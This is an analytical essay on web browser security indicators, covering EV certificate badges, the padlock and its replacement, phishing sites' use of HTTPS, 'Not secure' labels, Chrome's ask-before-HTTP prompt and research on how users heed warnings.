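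Callan's figures support the inference that someone who sees an EV badge is probably not on a phishing site. They don't show that people on a fake site will notice that the badge is missing. The inference might also fail if browsers taught everyone to rely on it. Hall thought it would hold, because a certificate authority would revoke the certificate after the first phishing campaign and refuse the company another, so the fraudster would need to set up a new company each time. Carroll had done that for $177. Eric Mill, who had run a website that phishers imitated, thought that even $1,000 and two weeks' work would be an ordinary expense for an organised attack.

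Doug Beattie, of the certificate authority GlobalSign, believed that the paperwork deterred fraudsters because it left a trail. Nick Lamb replied on Thayer's list that in Britain people could simply lie to the company register. He knew of one prosecution for this in modern times, and the defendant had exposed the problem by registering a bogus company in the names of well-known politicians. Lamb's example weakens Beattie's argument but doesn't refute it, because an EV check goes beyond the register.

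Critics of EV certificates also relied on a weak statistic. Peter Gutmann argued that the certificates were useless because phishing had not declined when they were new or in the years since. But only a minority of sites ever had them, and total phishing could have grown for many other reasons. Robin Lin suggested counting the attacks on each organisation before and after it bought an EV certificate. Matt Palmer proposed much the same test, using the number of customers who reported that phishers had deceived them, but he knew of no certificate company that had published one. Such a test would have addressed whether buying a certificate reduces phishing against a bank, and it could have been run without control over a browser.

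### The careful minority

An average over millions of users can hide a few very attentive ones, and several defenders of the badge said they were among them. Daniel Marschall, who used free certificates on his own sites and had no money at stake, wrote in reply to Thayer that he always looked for the badge on important sites such as Google and PayPal, and that he would leave immediately if PayPal ever showed him a plain padlock.

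Corey Bonnell pointed out that Marschall was wrong about Google, which did not use EV certificates. PayPal had one, but Rudenberg had already noted that Chrome on Windows had not shown PayPal's badge since early 2018 because of the certificate's particular chain of signatures. Marschall's rule for PayPal would therefore have driven him away from the real site in the most popular browser on the most popular desktop system. He knew what an EV certificate was and cared enough to argue about it in public. Bonnell thought his mistake illustrated how much ordinary people had to know to rely on the badge.

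Leo Grove, who worked for the certificate authority SSL.com, gave an example more favourable to the badge. A neighbour who had just bought a pair of loafers online asked him to check the website. Grove saw an unfamiliar domain, a banner for Chanel and no EV certificate, and advised the neighbour to dispute the charge. Some weeks later the neighbour confirmed that the shop was a fraud. The missing badge contributed to a correct decision by someone who knew what it meant, but it was the weakest of the three clues because many honest shops had no EV certificate.

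Hall compared the badge with the watermark on a banknote. People do not check notes from a cash machine, but they may hold up a note from a ticket tout to the light. On this view, a security mark can be valuable even if people almost always ignore it. The Chrome experiment is not a good test of this because it mixed a few suspicious moments with many ordinary ones. However, a suspicious person could still find the company name in Page Info, much as she would have to hold up the banknote, though she no longer had the badge to remind her that there was something to check.

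The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. Beattie said that GlobalSign's customers would not pay extra for something without value. Mill answered that organisations often pay for security measures out of habit, such as making staff change their passwords regularly, which they did for years until research showed that it made passwords worse. In Mill's opinion, anyone who wanted a permanent place in the address bar had to show that it helped users, and browser makers did not need to show that the badge was harmful. This seems right for such a small space, and it explains why the lack of a measurable benefit was enough for Google and Mozilla to remove the badge.

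Beattie suspected that both companies also wanted to steer business towards Let's Encrypt, which they sponsored. Mill replied that Let's Encrypt was a non-profit organisation, and that the open renewal protocol it had promoted made it easier for its users to move to a competitor. The certificate sellers had a more obvious interest, since they charged a premium for EV certificates, and Gutmann had asked at the start of the discussion whether anyone would still pay it once the badge had gone.

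### Whether a better badge could have worked

Callan blamed the browser makers for the badge's failure. He argued that people notice when they are not wearing a seat belt because seat belts are everywhere, feel the same in every car and matter to them. The EV badge looked different in each browser and kept changing, and hardly anyone had explained it. Kurt Roeckx, whose job involved seat belts, answered that he usually forgot within a minute when he had to go without one.

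Walsh went further and claimed that there was no evidence that a browser could not display a website's identity effectively. He argued that browser makers had launched a poor design, never improved it in response to users, and then blamed the certificates. He noted that Mozilla took great care to teach people about its new tracking protection in the same release that removed the badge, so it evidently believed that users could learn to look for a new symbol. Julien Vehent replied with the findings of Jackson and colleagues on Internet Explorer 7 and of Thompson and colleagues on Chrome. Those findings are good evidence against the designs that people had used, but they don't show whether a better one could succeed, which the Google researchers describe as an open question.

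In one of a few proposals for a better design, Hall wanted Firefox to copy Safari by showing a green padlock and address for sites with EV certificates and black ones for all others, and to explain the colours in a pop-up for a few months. The Safari survey did not test this, because both of its designs were for sites with EV certificates, so nobody saw a black address for comparison. Still, people shown one, two or three green lights in the study by Sobey and colleagues had made little use of them, and a colour is easier to overlook than a name.

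Jakob Bohm raised a harder objection on Thayer's list. Browsers said they were replacing positive indicators with negative ones, he argued, but here they were removing a positive indicator without replacing it. This is true of the company name. A browser can sensibly mark every unencrypted page as insecure, but it cannot do the same for every site without an EV certificate, because most of those sites are honest. Thompson and colleagues recommended an active warning for a narrower group of sites, such as those whose domain looks suspiciously like a popular one. The browser would then make the comparison that people in nearly all the studies had failed to make.

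Software can also use EV certificates without the browser showing a badge. Entrust told its customers that major anti-phishing services considered EV certificates when deciding which sites were safe. If so, checking a company's documents may protect people who have never heard of the check. This gives some support for EV certificates, but it doesn't justify showing users the company's name.

The best evidence for a new design came too late to influence the announcements. At a conference in late August 2019, Stojmenovic, Spero and colleagues (2019), in *Website Identity Notification*, presented a prototype with simple notices about a site's verified identity. They found that the notices could help people tell real sites from potentially fraudulent ones. But some participants were suspicious of the notices and wrongly believed they could judge a site by its appearance, so the researchers concluded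 that people would also need some background knowledge.

One of the researchers, Robert Biddle, had worked on the two earlier studies in which redesigned indicators were easier to notice or understand. In the new study, people could sometimes use identity information to recognise a possible fraud, which is evidence that the information is not useless in itself. But the participants were using a prototype in a study, and the old badge had failed mainly because people busy with other things did not look at it. To find out whether the simpler notice would do better, a browser maker would have to give it to some users and compare how often they and users with only the padlock typed passwords and card numbers on suspicious and honest sites.

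## The padlock, from secure mark to settings icon

With the company name gone, the padlock was the last positive indicator in Chrome's address bar. Google had made the padlock more reassuring in 2016 by adding the word "Secure", but in 2018 it said it meant to remove the padlock too. Between those years, HTTPS had become common on both honest sites and phishing sites.

### Adding the word "Secure"

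The 2016 redesign started from two chance observations. Google staff doing field work in India met many tech-savvy people who did not connect Chrome's symbols with security, and one researcher's American sibling was just as confused. Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, therefore built a Chrome extension that waited for the user to open a suitable page, then showed a picture of the address bar and asked what the symbol beside the address meant. Between May and September 2015, 1,329 people answered, 733 about the green padlock and 596 about the white page symbol that Chrome then used for plain HTTP.

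Almost all the answers about the padlock mentioned security, and 40% described the connection. Only about 3% wrongly said HTTPS meant the site was trustworthy. That figure may be too low, because 36% mentioned security only in general terms, such as "The website is secure", and some of those respondents may have meant the site rather than the connection.

Far fewer volunteers understood the HTTP symbol. Only 21% of the answers described the page or connection as not secure, while 9% identified the symbol as the website's own icon and 1.5% described the page as secure. The volunteers had mostly heard of the survey through technology news sites and the Chrome Web Store, and 90% were men. Felt and colleagues expected other users to understand even less.

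The team then tested replacements by drawing eight shapes in five colours and asking 1,000 people to choose between pairs of them to represent a secure or an insecure connection. No shape was a clear winner. The padlock and the shield did about equally well as signs of a secure connection, and the researchers kept the padlock because people had already learned from browsers to look for it.

To find words to go with the symbols, they showed 6,462 people a mock browser page with one of 21 combinations of symbol and text. They asked how safe people would feel, which of four threats the page might pose, and what they would do next. The threats were malware, altered content, a technical bug, and theft of what the user read or typed. These are the results for four of the seven texts that appeared beside the green padlock:

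| Text beside the padlock | Felt "not at all safe" | Saw none of the threats | Would browse normally | Would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| https | 23% | 64% | 51% | 20% |
| Secure | 12% | 65% | 41% | 17% |
| Safe | 20% | 54% | 37% | 26% |
| Encrypted | 23% | 56% | 33% | 28% |

"Encrypted" was arguably the most accurate of these words, but it drove more people away. Felt and colleagues thought "https" and "Secure" did best, and preferred "Secure" because it is less technical and pairs with "Not secure".

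Indicators scored better in the tests when they reassured people, even though a padlock does not rule out malware. Felt and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to use HTTPS against phishing, because malicious sites with HTTPS were no longer unusual. They also noticed that people read the symbols as signs of security in general, yet they chose the word for which the most people saw no threat. That word did no harm on an honest site, but Chrome 53, which introduced the new symbols, would also show it on a dishonest one.

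### Taking the word away again

Emily Schechter, a product manager for Chrome's security (not the Schechter of the 2007 bank study), announced the reversal in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* in May 2018. Chrome 69, due that September, would drop the word "Secure" and the "https" at the front of the address. She argued that users should expect the web to be safe and that the browser should warn them when it was not. Chrome was about to label every plain HTTP page "Not secure", so an unmarked page could come to mean a secure one. 9to5Google noted that 68% of Chrome's traffic on Windows and Android already used HTTPS by that February. Chrome 69 kept a grey padlock, but Google intended to remove that too.

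VentureBeat's *Chrome will remove secure label on HTTPS sites in September* (2018) called the removal "an odd decision". The writer liked to see the green label just before logging in or entering card details. Many people probably felt the same, but a fraudster would also want them to see the label at that moment.

### Padlocks on phishing sites

A year later the FBI advised the public not to trust a site "just because it has a lock icon", and to check links for misspellings and wrong domains instead. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns*, appeared on 10 June 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI warns that hackers are using secure websites to trick users* (2019). The FBI said that security training had taught people to look for the lock, and that criminals were now exploiting their trust in it. The notice contains a version of the misunderstanding it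 was meant to correct. It describes certificates as third-party verification that a site is secure, although most certificates verify only that somebody controls a domain.

The best series on phishing sites with HTTPS comes from PhishLabs, an anti-phishing company. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, published the results each quarter. In the third quarter of 2017, PhishLabs found HTTPS on almost a quarter of the 54,631 phishing sites it examined. In Global Security Mag's *APWG research indicates that 25% of phishing sites are now abusing HTTPS*, a PhishLabs manager says the share had been under 3% a year earlier. Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* puts that earlier share at about 5% and gives the figures for 2018. The figure for early 2019, just before the FBI's notice, comes from *58% of Phishing Websites Now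 Use HTTPS*, on the blog of The SSL Store, a certificate seller. Later figures come from PhishLabs itself and from APWG's reports, starting with the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2019*.

| Quarter | Phishing sites using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2016 | under 3%, or about 5% |
| Third quarter 2017 | almost 25% |
| First quarter 2018 | 35% |
| Third quarter 2018 | 49% |
| First quarter 2019 | 58% |
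| Fourth quarter 2019 | almost 75% |
| Third quarter 2020 | 80% |
| First quarter 2021 | 83% |
| Second quarter 2021 | 82% |

Rates varied somewhat around the global figure. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021), only 56% of the phishing sites that another company recorded in Brazil used HTTPS, and the share rose to 70% in the following quarter. Google wrote in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, but it gave no number.

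Free certificates made most of this possible. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021* (2021), 90% of the certificates on phishing sites were domain-validated. PhishLabs also found two phishing sites with EV certificates, both on hacked servers belonging to legitimate companies. A browser that still displayed the EV badge would have shown the legitimate company's name above the phishing page.

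### How much a padlock told the visitor

The figures for phishing sites are only half of what a visitor needs. A padlock is evidence that a site is honest only to the extent that honest sites have padlocks more often than phishing sites do. Its weight as evidence is therefore a ratio:

P(lock | honest site) / P(lock | phishing site)

The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the probability of a padlock on a site that is in fact honest. A visitor who starts with some odds that a site is honest should multiply them by this ratio on seeing a padlock. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For a missing padlock the ratio is:

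P(no lock | honest site) / P(no lock | phishing site)

PhishLabs' manager put the share of phishing sites with HTTPS in 2016 at under 3%, so 3% is a cautious input. The 50% used for honest sites is an assumption based on Felt and colleagues' report that more than half of page loads used HTTPS by then, though a share of page loads is not quite the same as a share of sites. With these inputs, the padlock's weight was about 17 (0.50 / 0.03), and the weight of a missing padlock was about 0.52 (0.50 / 0.97).

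Suppose someone follows a link in an email and, before checking for a padlock, puts the odds that the site is honest at 9 to 1, which is a 10% chance of phishing. These odds are also assumed. In 2016, a padlock raised them to 150 to 1, a chance of phishing below 1%, and a missing padlock lowered them to about 4.6 to 1, a chance of 18%.

For a recent year, we use the last figure in the PhishLabs series, which is that 82% of phishing sites used HTTPS in the second quarter of 2021. We assume that 95% of honest sites used it, based on the Chromium Blog's 2023 figure for page loads in Chrome on Windows. The table also includes a case in which phishing and honest sites use HTTPS at the same rate.

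| Case | HTTPS on honest sites | HTTPS on phishing sites | Weight of a lock | Weight of a missing lock | Chance of phishing with a lock | Chance of phishing without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50% (assumed) | 3% | 17 | 0.52 | 0.7% | 18% |
| 2021 | 95% (assumed) | 82% | 1.16 | 0.28 | 9% | 29% |
| Equal use | 95% (assumed) | 95% (assumed) | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

On these figures, trusting the padlock was a fairly good rule in 2016 because most phishers had not yet bothered with certificates. People who thought the padlock certified a site's honesty were mistaken, since it never had. By 2021 the same rule barely reduced the risk. Eric Rescorla had predicted the same process for EV certificates if people came to trust them, but domain-validated certificates were free for phishers.

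A missing padlock could be much stronger evidence on a page where every honest operator would use encryption. If 95% of genuine bank login pages had HTTPS in 2016, a genuine page was about 0.05 times as likely as a fake one to lack a padlock (0.05 / 0.97). A missing padlock would then change the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of the page being honest to about 2 to 1 against. In the 2007 bank study, however, apparently no participant stopped because the padlock was missing.

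The recent figures depend heavily on which honest sites one counts. For the third quarter of 2020, PhishLabs reported HTTPS on 80% of phishing sites and cited a survey that found it on only 66.8% of all websites. Those figures give the padlock a weight of 0.84 and a missing padlock a weight of 1.66, so a padlock would have made a site slightly more likely to be phishing. But the survey counts a neglected hobby page the same as a large bank's site, and people spend much of their time on large sites. The page-load figure is probably a better guide to what visitors encounter, though neither figure measures how many of the honest pages that ask for a password use HTTPS, which would be the most relevant comparison.

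The last row of the table does not depend on the choice of 95%. If the same share *s* of honest and phishing sites use HTTPS, the padlock's weight is *s* / *s* and the weight of a missing padlock is (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*). Both equal 1 for any share strictly between 0 and 100%. When the two shares are high but not quite equal, the padlock's weight stays close to 1, but the weight of a missing padlock can vary widely. With HTTPS on 97% of honest sites and 94% of phishing sites, a missing padlock halves the odds that a site is honest. With the figures swapped, it doubles them. Differences that small are not a sound basis for public advice.

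A missing padlock remained very strong evidence that the connection was exposed. Chrome never showed a padlock on a plain HTTP page, so the probability of seeing no padlock on an exposed connection was 1. Pages with working HTTPS normally had one, so the probability of seeing no padlock on a protected connection was close to 0. The main exceptions were HTTPS pages that loaded something, such as an image, over plain HTTP, which left part of the page exposed. Phishers' use of certificates did not change either probability.

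### An unfamiliar plant shop

By 2021 the padlock was little evidence that a site was honest, but some visitors treated it as decisive. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Each saw a picture of a legitimate online shop they had never visited and imagined ordering plants from it. The researchers, who all worked for Google, randomly showed each person an address bar with the usual padlock, no icon, or a "tune" icon, which looks like a pair of sliders and represents settings in many programs. About half saw a phone screen and the rest a desktop one, which made no significant difference to their ratings.

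| | Padlock | Tune icon | No icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably continue with the order | 74% | 53% | 50% |
| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 44% | 23% | 26% |
| Would continue, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 21% | 17% |
| Would continue, among the others | 63% | about 63% (calculated) | 61% |

Most people judged the shop by its appearance and contents. Removing the padlock made almost no difference to orders among those who did not mention it. Orders fell mainly among the quarter or so who noticed that it was missing. One of them wrote, "This website isn't trustworthy because there isn't a lock symbol before the URL."

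Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the overall fall from 74% to about 50% is good evidence that the padlock changed what people said they would do. The 17% and 21% do not measure the effect of the icon alone, because people who already distrusted the shop may have looked for a reason and noticed the padlock was missing.

People's survey answers may not match what they do when they shop. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspected that shoppers outside a survey think about the padlock less, and that someone who really wants a product is more likely to continue without it. Google's experiment with the EV badge had found no overall change in behaviour, but that result may not apply to the padlock, which people had used for longer and saw far more often.

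At the end of the survey, all respondents saw the padlock and ticked the meanings they thought it had. The most common choices were "the website is secure" (74%) and "the connection to the website is secure" (70%), and 51% ticked "it is safe to enter data on this web site". Only 11% ticked connection security alone.

This is the source of Google's later statement that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research correctly understood the padlock's precise meaning. The statement is fair if the emphasis is on "precise", but 70% of the participants knew that the padlock had something to do with the connection. The test was also stricter than the 2015 test. Felt and colleagues accepted "safe to enter data" as a correct answer about the connection if the person seemed to mean that nobody could intercept the data, but von Zezschwitz and colleagues counted anyone who ticked a similar option as expecting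 too much.

A list of options may also suggest meanings that people would not have thought of themselves. This could explain part of the difference from 2015, when only about 3% of a more expert group said unprompted that HTTPS meant a site was trustworthy. The 11% figure is therefore best read as the share who chose only the right answer when the survey also offered several tempting wrong ones. In a different test in Britain, only 5% of adults understood the padlock's significance, according to one of the researchers in The Conversation's *The vast majority of us have no idea what the padlock icon...*.

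More importantly, among people who had mentioned the padlock, those who misunderstood it were more likely to find the shop trustworthy (88%) than those who understood it correctly (75%). Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2019) in which more participants clicked on phishing links, or typed passwords on phishing sites, when the browser showed signs of HTTPS. If that result is right, the padlock made people more likely to fall for phishing.

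Earlier in the survey, the researchers studied Page Info, the panel that the icon opens, by asking people where they would click to learn more about the shop's trustworthiness. Half of those with a padlock clicked on it, and 40% of those with the tune icon clicked on that. Of those with no icon, 16% clicked on the empty space where it used to be and another 23% tried the browser's menu.

Everyone then saw a picture of Page Info showing that the connection was secure. This reassured most of those who had mentioned the missing padlock. The share of them who would continue with the order rose from 21% to 78% in the group with the tune icon, and from 17% to 78% in the group with no icon. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues took this as a reason to make Page Info easy to find, because its text can convey what an icon cannot.

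However, the panel gave these people no information about the shop. A phishing site with a valid certificate would show the same line about a secure connection, and they might well have trusted that site too. The words are more accurate than the padlock, but the survey does not show that people drew more accurate conclusions from them. The researchers would have needed to include a dishonest shop to test that.

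### The tune icon

On 2 May 2023, Google announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with the tune icon. The Chromium Blog described the padlock as a remnant of an era when HTTPS was rare and Internet Explorer popped up an alert to say that a connection was secure. It compared that alert to the "Everything's Okay" alarm in *The Simpsons*. Now that HTTPS was normal, Google wanted Chrome to treat security as the default and stop displaying a symbol that people mistook for a sign of trustworthiness. The change was due in Chrome 117 in September 2023, on desktop and Android at the same time.

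Google gave three reasons for choosing that icon, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. The icon does not imply that a site is trustworthy. The survey supports this well, because people who saw the tune icon were hardly more willing to order than people who saw nothing.
2. It is more obviously clickable. Here the survey points both ways. Overall, fewer people clicked the tune icon than the padlock, but among those who had not mentioned the padlock, 32% clicked the tune icon and only 26% of the corresponding group clicked the padlock.
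3. People commonly associate it with settings and other controls. Google offered no measurement for this, though the icon's use in other software makes it plausible.

Google also had evidence from real browsing, from an experiment begun in 2021 that replaced the padlock with a more neutral icon for some Chrome users. According to the Chromium Blog, these users opened the panel more often and did not express the confusion that can follow a large change to a program. This is a better test of whether people click the icon than a survey that tells them to look for information about trustworthiness. But Google published no numbers with the claim, and the experiment may not have tested the tune icon, since 9to5Google reports that Chrome had earlier tried a downward-pointing chevron. The claim also does not show whether users became better or worse at avoiding fraudulent sites.

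The security researcher Scott Helme, who had bet that the padlock would go in 2023, welcomed the change. After watching Chrome remove the word "Secure", the green colour and the "https" one after another, he thought the end of the padlock was inevitable. On the desktop, Google kept the padlock but moved it into Page Info, next to the connection details, where it had a narrower meaning and users had to look for it.

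Google planned to remove the padlock from Chrome's address bar on the iPhone without replacing it. The padlock served only to reassure users there, which Google no longer wanted it to do. Users could not tap it, so a settings icon in its place would have had no purpose.

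## Marking insecure pages, from a label to a permission prompt

While Google was removing reassuring marks from encrypted pages, it was also adding warnings to unencrypted ones. Until 2017, Chrome marked plain HTTP pages with only a neutral symbol, which understated the risk. In *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*, Emily Schechter (2016) cited findings that people do not take a missing "secure" icon as a warning, and that they stop noticing warnings they see too often. Chrome therefore had to show something on HTTP pages, but a warning on all of them would have appeared often, because HTTPS had only just passed half of Chrome's page loads on desktop computers.

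Google therefore began with the pages where visitors had the most to lose. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018) describes the later steps in Chrome, and Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019) describes those in Firefox.

| Date | Browser | What the browser marked as insecure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Chrome 56 | HTTP pages with a password or card field |
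| 2017 | Firefox | HTTP login pages |
| By mid-2018 | Chrome | Also HTTP pages where the user typed something, and all HTTP pages in Incognito mode |
| July 2018 | Chrome 68 | All HTTP pages |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 | The label turned red when the user typed on an HTTP page |
| October 2019 | Firefox 70 | All HTTP pages, with a crossed-out padlock |

Schechter originally planned to give every HTTP page the red triangle that Chrome used for broken HTTPS. The 2018 version instead showed red only when people typed on an HTTP page. Firefox 70 kept its padlock on encrypted pages but changed it from green to grey, so that the crossed-out padlock on insecure pages would stand out.

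Thompson and colleagues, the Chrome researchers who had tested the EV badge, summarized the idea on a 2019 conference slide as "check engine" versus "engine OK". A car turns on a warning light when it detects an engine fault. The padlock worked roughly like an "engine OK" light that stays on during every journey and relies on the driver to notice when it goes out.

A warning label on insecure pages is useful only if most pages are secure. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of Chrome's page loads that used HTTPS at about 30–45% in 2015. A label on all HTTP pages would have appeared on more than half of the pages people opened, and because nearly all of those visits were harmless, people would have learned to ignore it. By about 2020 the HTTPS share had reached 95–99%, so people rarely saw the label.

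Google also meant the label to speed up the adoption of HTTPS, writing in 2018 that it would motivate site owners to improve their security. Google reported that in nearly two years HTTPS had risen from 42% to 76% of Chrome's traffic on Android. Over the same period, the number of the top 100 websites that used HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 83. The label probably contributed, since few businesses want "Not secure" beside their name. But free certificates were also spreading at the time, so these figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the label.

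The growth largely stopped after 2020. The label had been in place for two years by then, and the operators of the remaining HTTP sites were evidently willing to tolerate it.

### Asking before the connection

Chrome now asks the user before it connects to a public site over plain HTTP. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced on 21 October 2026, in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, that Google had turned this on by default for all users. They found three faults in the old label: people can miss it, Chrome has no chance to show it when an HTTP address immediately forwards the visitor to another page, and it appears only after Chrome has made the connection and exposed the user's data. They consider the last fault the most serious.

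A larger or redder label might have helped with the first fault, but not with the other two. Suppose a customer of the bank at harbourbank.example is in a café and follows an old link that begins with "http". The bank's server would normally redirect her to its HTTPS site, but an attacker on the café's network can respond first and redirect her to harbour-bank.example, the look-alike domain, which has a valid certificate. The HTTP connection ends in a fraction of a second and the page she reaches uses HTTPS, so "Not secure" never appears.

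Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning* explains how the new prompt works:

1. The user clicks a link or types an address, and Chrome tries to connect over HTTPS, even if the link says "http".
2. If that succeeds, the page loads and the user sees no prompt.
3. If it fails and Chrome believes that HTTP might work, Chrome asks for permission before it connects over HTTP. The user can continue or go back.
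4. If the user continues, Chrome remembers the decision for 15 days, and each further visit to the site restarts the period.

Chrome does not offer HTTP as a fallback if the address began with "https" or if the site has instructed browsers to accept only HTTPS. The user sees an error page instead. A chain of redirects can produce several prompts, one for each insecure step, even when the final page uses HTTPS. The repeated prompts will annoy people who only wanted the final page, but the attack in the café happens at such an insecure step.

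Because of the fourth step, someone who visits an old HTTP site every few days may see the prompt once and never again. This prevents a lot of pointless clicking but reduces protection somewhat. According to Chromium's description, the permission depends on the site and the date, not the network, so a user who allowed the site at home on Monday would get no prompt for it in a café on Tuesday, where the risk is higher.

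Google also exempted local addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use for their settings page, and one-word names such as "intranet" inside a company. These sites cannot get an ordinary certificate because machines on many separate networks use the same address, so a certificate authority has no single owner to check. An attacker also has to be on the same local network to interfere. Thompson and colleagues concede that these connections can still be risky, but the connections were by far the largest source of HTTP traffic in Chrome. Leaving them out of the count raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

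The exemption depends on the form of the address, so it does not cover every site a company considers internal. ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* (2026), a Japanese report for IT managers, notes that an in-house HTTP site with an ordinary domain name can still trigger the prompt. Companies can add such sites to a list of exceptions, and individuals can turn the prompt off.

### How often people see the prompt

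Google worked toward this default over four years. It offered the prompt as an optional setting in 2022 and added the version that exempts local addresses in 2024. It then turned that version on for a small percentage of Chrome 141 users to measure how often it interrupted them. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. In April 2026 the prompt was due to reach the more than 1 billion people who had chosen Enhanced Protection, a stricter mode of Google's Safe Browsing service.

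The early figures from the general release are lower still. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* quotes Google as saying that nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warning in a given week, and that fewer than 1% see three or more. Warning rates on phones are lower. During the trial, Google contacted some of the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and expected them to move to HTTPS before the release. This may explain part of the fall, though the trial and release figures may cover different kinds of user.

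Most people see the prompt less than once a week, so they are unlikely to dismiss it as automatically as they ignored the old label. This addresses the worry about habituation that Schechter raised in 2016. But the numbers measure only how often people were interrupted, not how many turned back at the prompt or how many of those were in any danger.

Safari, Firefox and Edge also try HTTPS first, and let users turn on a warning before an HTTP page loads. According to Help Net Security, Google says that Chrome is the first browser to turn the warning on for everyone and hopes that others will follow.

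### Warnings about suspicious sites

The HTTP prompt doesn't protect users from phishing sites with valid certificates. Chrome has long shown a full-page warning for sites on Google's list of dangerous sites, and in October 2026 Google added a weaker warning for sites it only suspects are dangerous. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*, describes the new warning as an addition to Enhanced Protection. UA.News' *Google launches suspicious site warnings in Chrome*, which relays a report in The Verge, said it was unclear whether users without Enhanced Protection would get it too.

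Chrome treats a site as suspicious if it resembles known phishing, malware or fraud sites. It dims the page but leaves it visible, and shows a pop-up window over it. The user can mark the site as safe if Chrome is wrong. If Chrome considers a site dangerous, it hides the page behind a red screen. According to UA.News, the design comes from the two levels of warning that Chrome introduced for downloaded files in 2024.

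The two grades let Google warn about more sites without weakening its strongest warning. Every detector has to trade missed attacks against false alarms. If a browser has only one warning and shows it freely, people learn that the red screen is often wrong, but if it waits until it is nearly certain, it misses many new phishing sites. A weaker warning can cover the less certain cases, where false alarms are more likely. It also partly provides the active warning for look-alike domains that the Chrome team recommended in 2019, although it checks for resemblance to known fraud, which is a broader test than resemblance to a popular domain.

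### What people did at warnings in 2013 and 2014

The case for interrupting people with warnings depends on whether they heed them. Security researchers used to doubt that they did, largely because most participants in laboratory studies clicked past browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this in ordinary browsing, recording how often people continued to the site across 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013.

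| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate or encryption problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded more than three quarters of the malware and phishing warnings. They heeded even Firefox's certificate warning much more often than laboratory results had suggested. Earlier studies of similar Firefox warnings had found that 55% to 80% of participants continued past them, and in one of those studies over 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them.

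The figures come from people who agreed to share data with the browser makers and who might be less cautious than others. The Firefox figure for certificates is less reliable than the rest because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions. The study also had no group without warnings, so some people who turned back might have left the site anyway. That cannot explain much of the result, though, because they were already on their way to the page when the warning appeared.

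People clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings, 37 points more than for Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt looked for reasons for the gap. The number of clicks needed was probably not one of them, because people passed Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's even though it took more clicks. Up to 15 points of the gap could have arisen because Chrome let nobody past the certificate warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its rate left out the cases where people would have been most careful.

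Another possible reason was that Firefox could store an exception for a site permanently, whereas Chrome repeated its warning at every visit. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would see two warnings in Firefox and continue past one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she would see ten and continue past nine, a rate of 90%, although she behaved in the same way. The repetition may also teach her to click without reading. Chrome's new HTTP prompt reduces this repetition by remembering a decision for 15 days, which puts it between the two designs of 2013.

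A laboratory study by Egelman and others, which Akhawe and Felt summarize, directly compared active and passive warnings. Sixty people who thought they were in a shopping study received imitation phishing emails, and those who followed the links saw a warning. The phishing succeeded with 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its active one and none of those who saw Firefox's active one. These differences are large, although the groups were small.

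Passive warnings can work. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long study inside a company, participants received simulated phishing emails, some with a warning at the top. The warnings greatly reduced both clicks on the links and dangerous actions afterwards, and a detailed warning worked no better than a short one. Readers have to pass the top of an email to get to the rest, whereas a browser's address bar lies outside the page. People can miss a passive label, as DeBlasio and colleagues say, but its position seems to matter a good deal.

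### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues shortened the text, put it in plain words and redesigned the warning to push people towards the safe choice (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). The button for going back was bright blue, and users had to click "Advanced" to see the link for continuing. In June and July 2014, the researchers assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to one of four warnings and counted how many turned back.

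| Text | Design | Turned back | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the design. After Chrome 37 released the grey version to all users in August 2014, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% some months later, by which time a novelty effect would probably have faded.

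The new text was much less effective. In a survey that accompanied the experiment, people saw the warning and chose whether ignoring it while checking their email might let a hacker read the email or infect their computer with malware. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the first answer, up from 37.7% with the old text but only about what guessing would produce. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's site, 65% chose every item on the list, including documents on their own computer.

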